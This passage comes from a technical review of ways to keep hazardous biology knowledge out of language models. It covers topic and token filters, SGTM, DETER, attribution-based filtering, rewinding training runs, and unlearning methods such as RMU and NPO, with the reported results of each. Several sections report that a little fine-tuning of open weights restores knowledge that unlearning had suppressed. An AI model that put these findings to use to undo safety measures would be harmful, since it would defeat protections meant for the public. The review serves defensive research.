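| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun A | Replace suspects | Replace other documents on the same topic | Replace random documents |
| Rerun B | Replace random documents | Replace suspects | Replace other documents on the same topic |
| Rerun C | Replace other documents on the same topic | Replace random documents | Replace suspects |

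For each question, the program would replace the same number of tokens under every treatment, and the two control treatments would leave all suspects in place. Every question would then have a result under each treatment, and all three reruns would lose about the same amount of text. If the suspects matter more than other text on the topic, replacing them should lower accuracy more. If replacing either one lowers accuracy equally, the search has found the right subject but not the right documents.

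The researchers would repeat this for several window lengths, for example by replacing the suspects in the last 1, 10 or 50 windows before each acquisition point. Suppose they study the questions the model learned during a stretch of 100 windows. Each rerun would start 50 windows before that stretch, to leave room for the longest replacement, and end 50 windows after it, covering 200 windows, or 40% of the original training. Three reruns for each of three lengths, plus two unaltered reruns to measure noise, would take about 4.4 times as much compute as training the model once.

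Such a stretch would include only about 42 of the 210 questions if the model learned them at an even rate. With 42 results per treatment, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% is about two standard errors, which is barely detectable. Measuring the log-probability of the right answer or adding questions on ordinary biology would make the study more sensitive. The researchers could also try the design on a smaller model first. Comparing a stretch with a high learning rate to one with a low rate would show whether the recent-window hypothesis holds better when the rate is high, as the forgetting experiments suggest.

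### Prevented or only delayed

The reruns have to continue over the original text after the altered window, with the probe run at every checkpoint, because a test at the end of that window can't show whether the model will learn the fact later. If the altered model catches up within a few windows, removing the suspects only delayed the learning. If it still gets the question wrong after 50 windows while the unaltered model gets it right, the removal had a lasting effect, although the model might still learn the fact from later text.

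The gap between the two models can also close because the unaltered one forgets. Speck and Shepard found no detectable difference between their models at the end of training. The passage about the invented person appeared nowhere else in the data, so the models trained without it could not have learned it later. Instead, the models trained on it had lost most of what they gained. A reader who sees only the gap could mistake this forgetting for delayed learning in the other model, so a study should plot each model's curve separately.

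The weak form of the recent-window hypothesis predicts that replacing the suspects in one window lowers accuracy at the acquisition point more than the control treatments do. The strong form predicts that the drop also lasts, and that replacing the suspects in the last 10 or 50 windows lowers accuracy only a little further. If accuracy falls much further with the longer replacements, a developer who searched only the latest window would have missed a large part of the cause.

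## Filtering the next training run

A developer planning the next model can leave hazardous text out of its training data. Most filters choose that text by topic, removing every document that looks like specialised biology, whether or not the earlier model learned anything from it. A developer could use a trace to remove fewer documents, targeting those that contributed to the earlier model's hazardous knowledge. But researchers have tested topic filters far more thoroughly, and tracing is worth the effort only if it improves on them.

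### Removing a whole topic

O'Brien and colleagues' filter had two stages. The first used a blocklist of specialised terms, which a language model extracted from 15,231 of the papers in Li and colleagues' forget set. After further checks, 6,178 terms remained. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier estimated whether each of the other documents contained proxy knowledge.

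The strong filter removes every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in the last stage. The weak filter works the same way in the main stage but uses the classifier in the last stage, where it removed 4.96%. A third filter uses the classifier in both stages. The researchers trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on each version of the data and repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

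| Filter | WMDP-Bio, robust subset | WMDP-Bio, cloze version | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

On the cloze version, all three filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The general scores hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so it probably doesn't mean that filtering improves models. Each filter added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

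The filtered models also resisted relearning. O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on the forget set for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, and found that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models protected by unlearning methods. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the unlearning but did not change the filtered models' scores. The researchers point out that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain, since WMDP's data and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

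Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. Filtered models did well on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A filter therefore protects less when a model can search the web, although a person with the same search tool could find the text without the model.

The benchmark also favours this filter because the blocklist terms come from the forget set, which includes papers that the question writers used. Hazardous knowledge that those papers don't cover may get past the blocklist more often than the scores suggest.

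Researchers at Anthropic found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models from scratch on what remained. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed a third of the margin over chance:

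(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Scores on ordinary chemistry and biology questions did not fall significantly. The post describes the model only as medium-sized, and a model that starts less than nine points above chance has little hazardous knowledge to lose. The two studies also differ less than they seem to, because the filters of O'Brien and colleagues removed 42% to 50% of the margin over chance on the robust subset, which is also multiple-choice.

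The Anthropic study also showed that a filter's accuracy on labelled examples can be a poor guide to its effect on the model. The researchers tested their classifiers on documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a definition of harmful content, had the highest F1 score, 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). A much smaller fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. But when the researchers used Sonnet to double-check the documents the small classifier had flagged, the trained model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained without any filter. Filtering with the small classifier alone worked better. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic test documents. They suggest influence functions as another way to choose text.

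### What an imprecise filter removes and leaves in

Two numbers describe a filter's errors. Call the documents that contain proxy knowledge the target documents. Then

precision = target documents removed / all documents removed

recall = target documents removed / all target documents

O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on 10,809 target documents and 19,521 others. Its recall was 98%, and it missed about 190 targets. Its precision was 44%, because about 13,500 of the roughly 24,100 documents it flagged were not targets.

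The blocklist removed 8.42% of the main pretraining corpus's documents, or 34.5 million out of about 410 million. If its precision was 44% there, as it was on the test documents, 19.3 million of the removed documents were not targets. But more than a third of the test documents were targets, and many of the rest were biology papers or web pages chosen because they contained blocklist terms. Target documents are surely much rarer on the web, so a larger share of the blocklist's matches there would be false alarms.

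A stricter classifier setting gives a rough idea of how rare target documents are. When O'Brien and colleagues removed only documents that scored above 0.5, they lost 0.94% of the corpus. The second column below assumes that 0.94% is the true share of target documents. Both columns keep recall at 98%.

| | Precision stays at 44% | Targets are 0.94% of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Target documents in the corpus | 15.5 million | 3.9 million |
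| Target documents removed | 15.2 million | 3.8 million |
| Target documents left in | 310,000 | 77,000 |
| Other documents removed | 19.3 million | 30.7 million |
| Precision | 44% | 11% |

The filter would remove 5% to 8% of the non-target documents, most of them about biology or medicine. The target documents it missed would total 94 million to 380 million tokens, at about 1,220 tokens each. Yet the filtered models scored close to chance on the cloze version. Perhaps documents with fewer than two specialised terms seldom contain much specialised knowledge. The missed documents may also have been too scattered for the model to build on what it learned from them before forgetting it.

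A 2% miss rate matters more when more documents state a fact. If twenty documents state Ada Verlinden's birthplace and the filter misses each one independently with a probability of 2%, it has a 67% chance of removing all twenty. It almost never leaves the five that the model needed in the earlier example. If a thousand documents state the fact, about twenty remain, which could be enough for the model to learn it. But real misses tend to share a cause. If five of the twenty biographies are in Dutch and the blocklist is in English, the filter will probably miss all five.

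### Filtering parts of documents

Filtering whole documents discards harmless text when only one paragraph is hazardous, and it misses that paragraph when the rest of the document looks harmless. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, which learned some French from occasional phrases in its English training documents.

Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. One version of the filter sets the loss on medical tokens to zero but leaves them in the input, as Quirke and colleagues did with influential tokens. The other also replaces each medical token in the input with a placeholder.

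The researchers compared the filtered models with unfiltered ones that had the same loss on medical text. With placeholders, the largest filtered model matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both compute gaps grew with model size. On two medical exams, models trained on either kind of filtered data scored near chance. Token filtering also slightly lowered scores in biology.

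The placeholder version also resisted relearning better than the zero-loss version. At the largest model size, the placeholder model needed 13 times as many tokens as an unlearned model to regain its medical ability, while the zero-loss model needed only 3 times as many. This supports the suspicion that Quirke and colleagues would have seen a larger effect if they had also hidden the influential tokens from the model.

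Token filtering is still vulnerable to text that the labels miss. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold, which removes more medical text and more of everything else. Larger models recovered much of the lost general ability from the remaining text, but performance still fell somewhat in all areas.

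They also note that their classifier detects medical knowledge, which is not quite the same as text that makes a model better at medicine, so some influential tokens may look harmless and pass through the filter. Like the Anthropic researchers, they suggest filtering by influence as future work.

### Training methods that allow for missed text

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, accept that some hazardous text will go unlabelled and try to control where the model stores what it learns from it. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), reserves a small part of the network for the hazardous topic:

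1. Text labelled as hazardous changes only the reserved weights.
2. Some of the text labelled as safe trains the rest of the network while the reserved part is switched off, so that the network learns to work without it.
3. All remaining text, including any hazardous text that the labels missed, trains the whole network.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method relies on the third step. Once the reserved part has specialised in the topic, unlabelled text on that topic produces larger relative changes there than other text does. Removing the reserved weights therefore removes much of what the model learned from that unlabelled text.

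To measure how much remained, the researchers trained models with up to 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed the Spanish from the models. In one run, where the labels missed 144 million Spanish tokens, the model was about as good at Spanish after the removal as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the missed text had leaked. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when the labels missed up to 40% of the Spanish, and larger models leaked less. With ordinary filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

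In a test closer to real filtering, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. At any given level of general ability, the SGTM model had less biology knowledge than models trained on filtered data, but SGTM needed about 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general ability.

However, SGTM was no harder to reverse than a strict filter. Models trained with either method regained the knowledge after further training on 92 million tokens of biology, compared with 85 million for a filter that removed only articles labelled as biology and 13 million for an unlearning method. The whole training set contained about 137 million tokens of labelled biology, so the model had to relearn much of it from scratch. The models were too small to test on WMDP, and Shilov and colleagues measured only their loss on text.

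*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) begins suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining. It first ranks documents by medical content and removes the highest-ranked ones, up to 20% of the tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step in the opposite direction on the documents with the most medical content, which makes the model worse at predicting them. Glarou and Jaggi trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights and measured how much medical text each one needed before its loss on medical papers matched that of an unfiltered model. The table gives the results for the largest size. The loss columns show the change from the unfiltered model, so higher values mean more damage.

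| Method | General loss | Loss on biology questions | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | +0.06 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | +0.01 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

Suppression multiplied the text needed by about 20, compared with about 3 in the smallest model. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining. Each model size had only one pretraining run, so chance differences between runs could affect the trend.

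Suppression helps with missed documents only if its effect spreads to them. Some evidence suggests it does, since suppressing web pages also made the models worse on medical papers and exam questions. But the method adds a new risk, because suppressing a harmless document that the classifier selected by mistake makes the model worse at predicting useful text.

The amounts of relearning in these studies are not comparable. Filtering alone resisted relearning for 300 million tokens in one study, 85 million in another and 0.10 million in the third. O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to questions, whereas the other two studies measured loss on text, which can fall as a model learns the style and vocabulary of scientific papers. The models, topics and filters also differed. O'Brien and colleagues and Shilov and colleagues both found that filtering resisted relearning for longer than unlearning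 did. Glarou and Jaggi applied unlearning only to models trained on filtered data, where it made relearning a little harder. No study has compared SGTM, DETER and token filtering on hazardous-knowledge questions at the scale of O'Brien and colleagues' models.

### Filters chosen by attribution

None of these methods uses a trace. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue for using one in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, on the grounds that moderation classifiers recognise only categories of harm defined in advance. An attribution method could, in principle, find harmful examples outside those categories.

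The main evidence against this hope is the post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, in which removing the fine-tuning examples ranked highest for a behaviour usually reduced it no more than removing random examples did. One of the behaviours was telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained such wording, yet removing the top-ranked 10% did not make the model say it less.

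A further experiment suggests why. The researchers fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, and most of the behaviours still appeared, though some were weaker. They suspect the model had already learned to act like an assistant in an earlier stage, and that almost any fine-tuning data brings this out. However, coding problems did not teach the model to refuse harmful requests, and removing the top-ranked examples did reduce refusals.

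Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports a related result from fine-tuning on example answers (SFT). The team studied a harmless fault in Gemini, which sometimes doubted that the year was 2026. They fine-tuned a Gemini model on 10,000 prompts, with answers written either by another Gemini model or by other developers' models. About 7% of the prompts had answers that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with answers from the other developers' models removed the fault, but dropping the prompts altogether had almost no effect, apparently because the model picked up the fault from the remaining examples. The post concludes that attribution works when a behaviour needs a few particular examples, but fails when any large enough part of the data will produce it.

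These results probably don't extend to hazardous facts. A model can learn to sound like an assistant from coding problems, but it can't learn from them where Ada Verlinden was born. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for general tendencies. That would explain why filtering suppressed biology knowledge in their models, while other researchers found that filtering toxic text didn't reliably make models safer.

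The fine-tuning experiments were also small. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* used 1% of the original fine-tuning data and trained only a small set of added weights. Filtering worked somewhat better when the starting model had skipped the earlier assistant-like training.

Their control experiment is more discouraging for influence scores, because it used a behaviour that filtering could remove. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model fine-tuned on the mixture gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. The researchers then removed half the data in several ways:

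| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Financial examples among them | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence scores | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| A linear classifier on the model's activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| A language model reading each example | 5,837 | 0.0% |

EK-FAC barely beat random removal, whereas a language model that read the examples found nearly all the bad ones. When harmful text has a recognisable topic, a good topic classifier may therefore be more accurate than a trace and easier to build. Better attribution methods may narrow the gap. Kowal and colleagues report that, in similar artificial tests, their concept-based scores removed data causing misalignment more effectively than ordinary influence functions, using the same amount of compute.

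### A few sources or many

A trace is most useful when only a few documents contain the knowledge. If twenty biographies are the only source for Verlinden's birthplace, filtering out those twenty prevents the model from learning it and keeps every other biography. Even removing a different set of 1,000 documents for each of the 868 robust WMDP-Bio questions would take out only 0.2% of the corpus, about a fortieth of what the strong filter removed.

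No one has shown that such a filter would work, and the retraining experiments of Sindlinger and colleagues and of Nadkarni and colleagues give reason to doubt it, since models retrained without the matching text still knew many of the facts. If the remaining evidence for an answer is spread over thousands of texts that never state it, adding more texts to the removal list soon amounts to filtering by topic.

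Removing the topic also weakens the model's knowledge of neighbouring sciences. The loss on biology questions rose in every filtered model that Glarou and Jaggi tested, although medicine was the target. In the Wikipedia experiment, the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. It left less biology knowledge in the model than the filter for biology articles alone, but it did disproportionate damage to those other subjects. The general tests used by O'Brien and colleagues would mostly miss this kind of damage, because few of their questions concern specialised biology.

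The retraining tests in the previous section can help a developer tell the two cases apart. A narrow filter may work if removing the suspected documents has a lasting effect. If the retrained model soon learns the fact anyway, the developer has to remove the whole topic or accept that the next model will learn it too.

A narrow filter has two further weaknesses. The next model will usually train on a different corpus, and a list of documents from the old one won't include new pages that state the same fact. The developer can also trace only the facts in the probe, so a filter built from 868 questions could lower the benchmark score while leaving most related knowledge in place. For hazardous biology as a whole, the evidence favours filtering by topic and using narrow removal only for a few facts whose sources have been shown to be rare.

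### Using traces to audit a filter

Traces may be more useful for finding a topic filter's mistakes than for replacing the filter. A developer can't easily find the documents it missed by reading documents at random. In the worked example, between 77,000 and 310,000 target documents remained among 375 million, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about two to eight of them.

A model trained on the filtered data makes the search more efficient, because any hazardous-knowledge question it learns to answer points to text that the filter left in. The developer could proceed as follows:

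1. Probe the filtered model's checkpoints with cloze questions and reworded versions, and keep the questions that it answers reliably.
2. Search the remaining text for each answer, and score documents for influence near the acquisition point.
3. Read the documents that rank highest on either list, and sort them by why the filter missed them. They might be in another language, use everyday words for technical ideas, or contain one relevant paragraph in a long page.
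4. Add examples of each kind to the classifier's training data, filter again, and check a fresh set of documents.
5. Retrain over a short stretch with the newly caught documents replaced, and compare the result with replacing other text.

The third step needs only a few correct suspects. A single Dutch biography of Verlinden would show that the blocklist needs Dutch terms, and those terms would catch pages that the influence scores ranked low. O'Brien and colleagues had a similar concern about their classifier. Most of their labelled examples were scientific papers, so before training they had a language model rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles. A trace could show which forms they missed.

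An audit could also look for harmless documents to restore. Between 19 and 31 million documents in the worked example were false alarms, and many would be useful to a model that answers questions about medicine. Restoring documents based on influence scores alone is unsafe, because a document can score near zero when many others state the same fact, and restoring the whole group would bring the knowledge back. The developer should restore documents in groups, train a model with them and repeat the probe.

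Larger models also retain more from each text, so a small filtered model may fail a question that a larger one would learn to answer from the same missed documents. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that filtering becomes less effective again in models much larger than theirs, if those models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. A developer who audits only a small trial model should therefore repeat the probe on early checkpoints of the full-sized one, while there is still time to change the remaining data.

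## Removing the knowledge from a model already trained

Filtering the data for the next training run doesn't change a model that is already trained. To change that model, a developer can repeat part of its training without the suspect documents or edit its weights directly. The better choice depends on whether the developer wants to undo the effect of certain documents or remove a piece of knowledge.

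### Undoing documents and removing knowledge

Triantafillou and colleagues call the first goal untraining and the second unlearning, although most papers use "unlearning" for both. Let D be the training data, S the documents the developer has identified (the forget set), and S_full every training document that expresses the knowledge. Write A(D) for the range of models that training on D could produce, given its randomness. The two goals are then

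untraining: match A(D without S)

unlearning: match A(D without S_full)

Untraining and unlearning coincide when the developer has found every relevant document. Suppose a trace finds only four of the twenty statements of Ada Verlinden's birthplace, and the model needs five to learn it. A model retrained without those four would still answer "Ghent" because sixteen remain, so perfect untraining leaves the answer unchanged. Unlearning requires the model to behave as if it had been trained on none of the twenty.

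A trace is directly useful for untraining because it identifies both the documents and their places in the data order. For unlearning, it provides only examples, and the method has to generalise from them to documents that nobody has found. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which untraining methods failed badly when researchers had identified only part of the corruption.

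A developer worried about hazardous knowledge may want more than either definition requires, because a perfectly unlearned model will still output "Ghent" if it can guess the answer from facts about the Ghent nurserymen.

### Rewinding the run

A developer who knows the data order and has saved checkpoints can untrain by rewinding:

1. Find the earliest suspect document in the data order.
2. Load the last checkpoint before it, with the optimiser state.
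3. Repeat the rest of the run in the original order, leaving out the suspects.

Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, showed that removal can be exact. His software replaced each suspect text with a dummy sequence that doesn't count towards the loss, so every other text stayed in its original batch. It also summed the losses in each batch instead of averaging them, because dropping a text from an average gives the others more weight. For models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, two runs of this procedure gave bit-for-bit identical weights and optimiser states. Repacking the remaining texts into new batches gave different weights.

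Developers have to record the order of the texts, the random seeds, the learning rates and the batch boundaries during the original run. For the largest model, these records took up 0.04% as much space as one checkpoint. But the tests covered short continuations of training on a single GPU, and nobody has shown the same exactness for a full pretraining run on thousands of GPUs.

The main obstacle is the compute required. If the model learns the hazardous knowledge a tenth of the way through the example run of 550 billion tokens, the developer has to repeat the remaining 495 billion. Removing the suspect text from one window would probably only delay the learning, so the developer would have to filter the repeated text as well. Starting from scratch would take only a ninth more compute and would let the developer filter the first tenth too. Early learning is realistic, since the OLMo 2 models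 in the retraining experiments learned many facts within their first few thousand steps.

The cost is higher still when the suspects are scattered. If m suspects lie at random places in the run, the earliest one comes on average about 1/(m + 1) of the way through, so

expected share of the run to repeat ≈ m / (m + 1)

The expected share of training to repeat is 50% for one document and 95% for the twenty statements about Verlinden. The same formula applies to the points at which a model learns each fact. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model knew the answers to roughly 210 of the robust WMDP-Bio questions without guessing. If it learned them at random times, it would learn the first about 0.5% of the way through training, so rewinding to before it knew any of them would mean repeating almost all of the training.

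Rewinding makes more sense when the knowledge came from a late change in the data. O'Brien and colleagues concentrated academic papers in the last 50 billion tokens of training, so returning to the start of that stage would repeat only 9% of the run. In one of Abdullah X's tests, the suspected data appeared late in the run, and the replay covered 41% of the steps. When he chose the data at random, the replay covered every step.

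### No clean point to return to

Rewinding to just before the acquisition point assumes that the model did not yet have the knowledge by then. If the knowledge builds up gradually, that checkpoint already holds most of it. In the earlier example, "Ghent" becomes the model's answer at the tenth checkpoint, but returning to the ninth leaves in place 97% of the rise in log-probability needed for that change. Even the fourth checkpoint has about half of the rise.

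Eichin and colleagues found a similar gap between partial and complete recall in Pythia. At 7% of the way through training, the 1-billion-parameter model could predict most of the tokens in its memorised sequences, but halfway through it could reproduce only about half of the sequences in full. A developer who restored the checkpoint from just before the model could reproduce a text in full would therefore often get a model that could already predict most of it.

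Any knowledge that remains at the earlier checkpoint may not matter if the developer can keep it out of all later text. On the fitted forgetting curve, the effect of the nine statements about Verlinden would fade to zero over about a hundred more windows. But if the filter misses one statement in the next window, the model will still answer "Ghent" at the tenth checkpoint. Larger models also keep some lasting effect from the text they are trained on, as Lesci and colleagues found.

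### Subtracting the documents' effect

A saved checkpoint can also help a developer who can't afford to repeat the run. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, load a checkpoint from before the model saw the suspects, train it briefly on the suspects alone, and subtract the resulting change from the finished model:

new weights = θ_final − α (θ₁ − θ₀) + β (θ₂ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the early checkpoint, θ₁ is that checkpoint after training on the suspects, and θ₂ is that checkpoint after training on text whose effect the developer wants to keep. The numbers α and β set how much to subtract and add. An early checkpoint is used because the finished model has already learned from the suspects, so the change from training on them again is less informative.

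In one test on the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2, training on false statements about well-known people and places lowered the model's accuracy on questions about them from 49.8% to 37.6%. Subtraction raised accuracy to 47.8% using the checkpoint immediately before the false statements, and to 45.7% using one from about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier, so the developer doesn't need a checkpoint from exactly the right point in training. However, the false statements came together at the end of training, which is a much simpler case than a fact spread over hundreds of windows.

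The order of the training data also affects unlearning methods that use only the finished weights. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) compared models fine-tuned in the same stages but in different orders. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, affected them differently, so a method that works well on one model may work poorly on another trained on the same text in a different order.

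### How the main unlearning methods work

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. The program takes a batch from the forget set, calculates the gradient of the loss, and moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss:

θ_new = θ + η ∇L_forget(θ)

Used alone, this soon damages the whole model. A common version, called gradient difference, also trains on a retain set, text whose content the model should keep. It minimises

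L = −L_forget + L_retain

The loss on the forget set has no upper limit, and a high loss does not necessarily mean that the model is ignorant. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about an invented author's book. A model retrained without the forget set gave a wrong but plausible title, while a collapsed model repeated the word "keen". Gradient ascent's objective favoured the collapsed model because the original model assigned a lower probability to the repeated word than to the wrong title. The retrained model's loss also varied between examples, so no single high value is the right target. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) limits how far gradient ascent can go, but Lu and colleagues point out that it still favours unlikely text, including gibberish.

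Representation misdirection (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, changes the model's internal activations instead of its outputs:

1. Choose a layer of the network and a fixed random direction u.
2. On text from the forget set, train the weights so that the activations at that layer move towards u.
3. On text from the retain set, train them so that the activations stay where they were.

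If h(x) stands for the activations on text x and h₀(x) for those of the original model, the loss is

L = ‖h(x_forget) − c u‖² + α ‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

where c sets how far the activations should move and α how strongly to protect the rest. Later layers then receive a signal that has little to do with the text, so the model gives poor answers on the topic.

Circuit breaking has the same two parts but a different target. It has no fixed direction and simply pushes the activations on the forget set away from their original direction:

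L = max(0, cos(h(x_forget), h₀(x_forget))) + α ‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖

The cosine is 1 if the activations still point in their original direction and 0 if they are at right angles to it. Once it reaches 0, the first term has no further effect. The aim is to disrupt the computation that leads to a harmful answer, including when the model is partway through writing it.

Rezaei and colleagues compared several methods on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 on all 200 and then tried to remove its knowledge of a tenth of them. The ideal model in the table was never trained on that tenth. GPT-4o judged which reference answer each response most resembled.

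| Model | Stopped giving the right answer | Answered like the ideal model | Kept facts about other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 19% | 14% | 94% |
| Ideal model | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Checkpoint subtraction | 84% | 42% | 82% |
| Gradient difference | 45% | 23% | 83% |
| NPO | 71% | 30% | 76% |
| RMU | 92% | 8% | 94% |

RMU did best in the first and last columns but failed at untraining. It seldom answered like a model that had never read the material, partly because it often refused to answer. A developer who wants to suppress hazardous answers may not mind this, provided the knowledge stays suppressed.

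### How easily the knowledge returns

Hazardous knowledge suppressed by unlearning usually doesn't stay suppressed if someone can train the model further. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods on WMDP-Bio, and none of them prevented relearning. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), the unlearning method NPO lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's WMDP-Bio accuracy to 26%, about what guessing gives. Three passes over a relearning set raised it to 51%, and training on 60 relearning examples in another test raised it to 63%. With the paper's own defence added, accuracy after the 60 examples was 36%.

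Sixty examples can hardly teach a model the answers to most of 1,273 questions, so the weights must still have contained much of the knowledge. The unlearning had mainly stopped the model from using it.

Quick recovery doesn't always prove that an unlearned model still had the knowledge, because a model that never had it can also learn it from the new training text. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. If harmless fine-tuning brings the knowledge back in the unlearned model but not in the retrained one, the forget set was still influencing the unlearned model.

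In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. An evaluation of the outputs alone would have found no difference between them, but when both were then trained on Korean text, the bilingual model learned it much faster.

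A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. This suggests that developers could make unlearning last by distilling the unlearned model, which means training a fresh model to copy its outputs. The fresh model learns the behaviour without inheriting the weights in which the old knowledge was hidden. In tests on Korean and arithmetic, distilled models took much longer to relearn what had been removed than models that were only unlearned, and some took nearly as long as models trained on perfectly filtered data.

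Training a fresh model takes a lot of compute, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it:

θ_student = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + α β N

N is random noise, and distillation then repairs the damage. A larger α removes more of the old knowledge but requires longer distillation. At the strongest setting, the method matched the durability of perfect filtering with 60% to 80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas a filter has to classify all of it.

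The results on hazardous knowledge are weaker. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the method made WMDP knowledge harder to relearn, but the model's general knowledge score (MMLU) fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar tradeoff. The researchers suspect they trained too little, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining used.

Other methods designed to resist relearning can reduce a model's general performance more. *SAUL* (2026) compared several methods at settings that all brought WMDP accuracy close to guessing. The model scored 54.2% on MMLU after the SAUL method and 41.4% after a method designed to resist relearning.

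How much durability matters depends on who can train the model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can restrict or monitor fine-tuning, and even a fragile removal method adds an obstacle. Once the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune the model to relearn the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are the better standard for that case, since they resisted relearning more than ten times as long as unlearned models did.

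### Whether traced documents make a better forget set

Every method above needs a forget set. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) notes that researchers often write one themselves or invent the facts to be forgotten. A forget set drawn from the pretraining data contains text the model was trained on, but building one requires access to the corpus. A developer who has traced the knowledge to pretraining documents has that access and could use the most influential ones instead of choosing documents by topic.

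Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, provide the most direct evidence on this choice. They sorted web documents from the training data of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model into 24 topics and 24 formats, sampled 5.68 million of them, and used TrackStar to score each document's influence on four benchmarks. For each topic, they made the model unlearn either the most influential documents or random documents on the same topic. The random documents are a good control here because they amount to a forget set chosen by topic.

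Unlearning used a version of gradient difference that balances the sizes of the two gradients. The project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, gives the median extra loss of accuracy from unlearning the influential documents, over 72 pairs of runs per benchmark:

| Benchmark | Extra loss of accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Social reasoning (SocialIQA) | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
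| Science and maths knowledge (MMLU) | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| Social science knowledge (MMLU) | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| Science reasoning (ARC-Challenge) | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

Attribution clearly helped only for social reasoning. It added almost nothing for the two knowledge benchmarks, which are the most like WMDP-Bio, and for science reasoning, random documents did slightly more damage than attributed ones. The whole study took about 37,000 GPU-hours, which is a lot of compute for so little improvement if the only aim is a better forget set. Influence on a few specific facts might still be more concentrated than influence on a benchmark with thousands of questions.

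The Georgia Tech researchers unlearned the influential documents instead of retraining the model without them, although Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes the experiment as a test of deleting the data. Unlearning a document can damage more than what the model learned from it, so the result shows that these texts are useful for targeting an ability, but not that the model acquired the ability from them.

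Influence scores can also reduce side effects within a forget set that the developer already has. Niu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, compare the gradient gᵢ of each forget document with the average gradient of the retain set:

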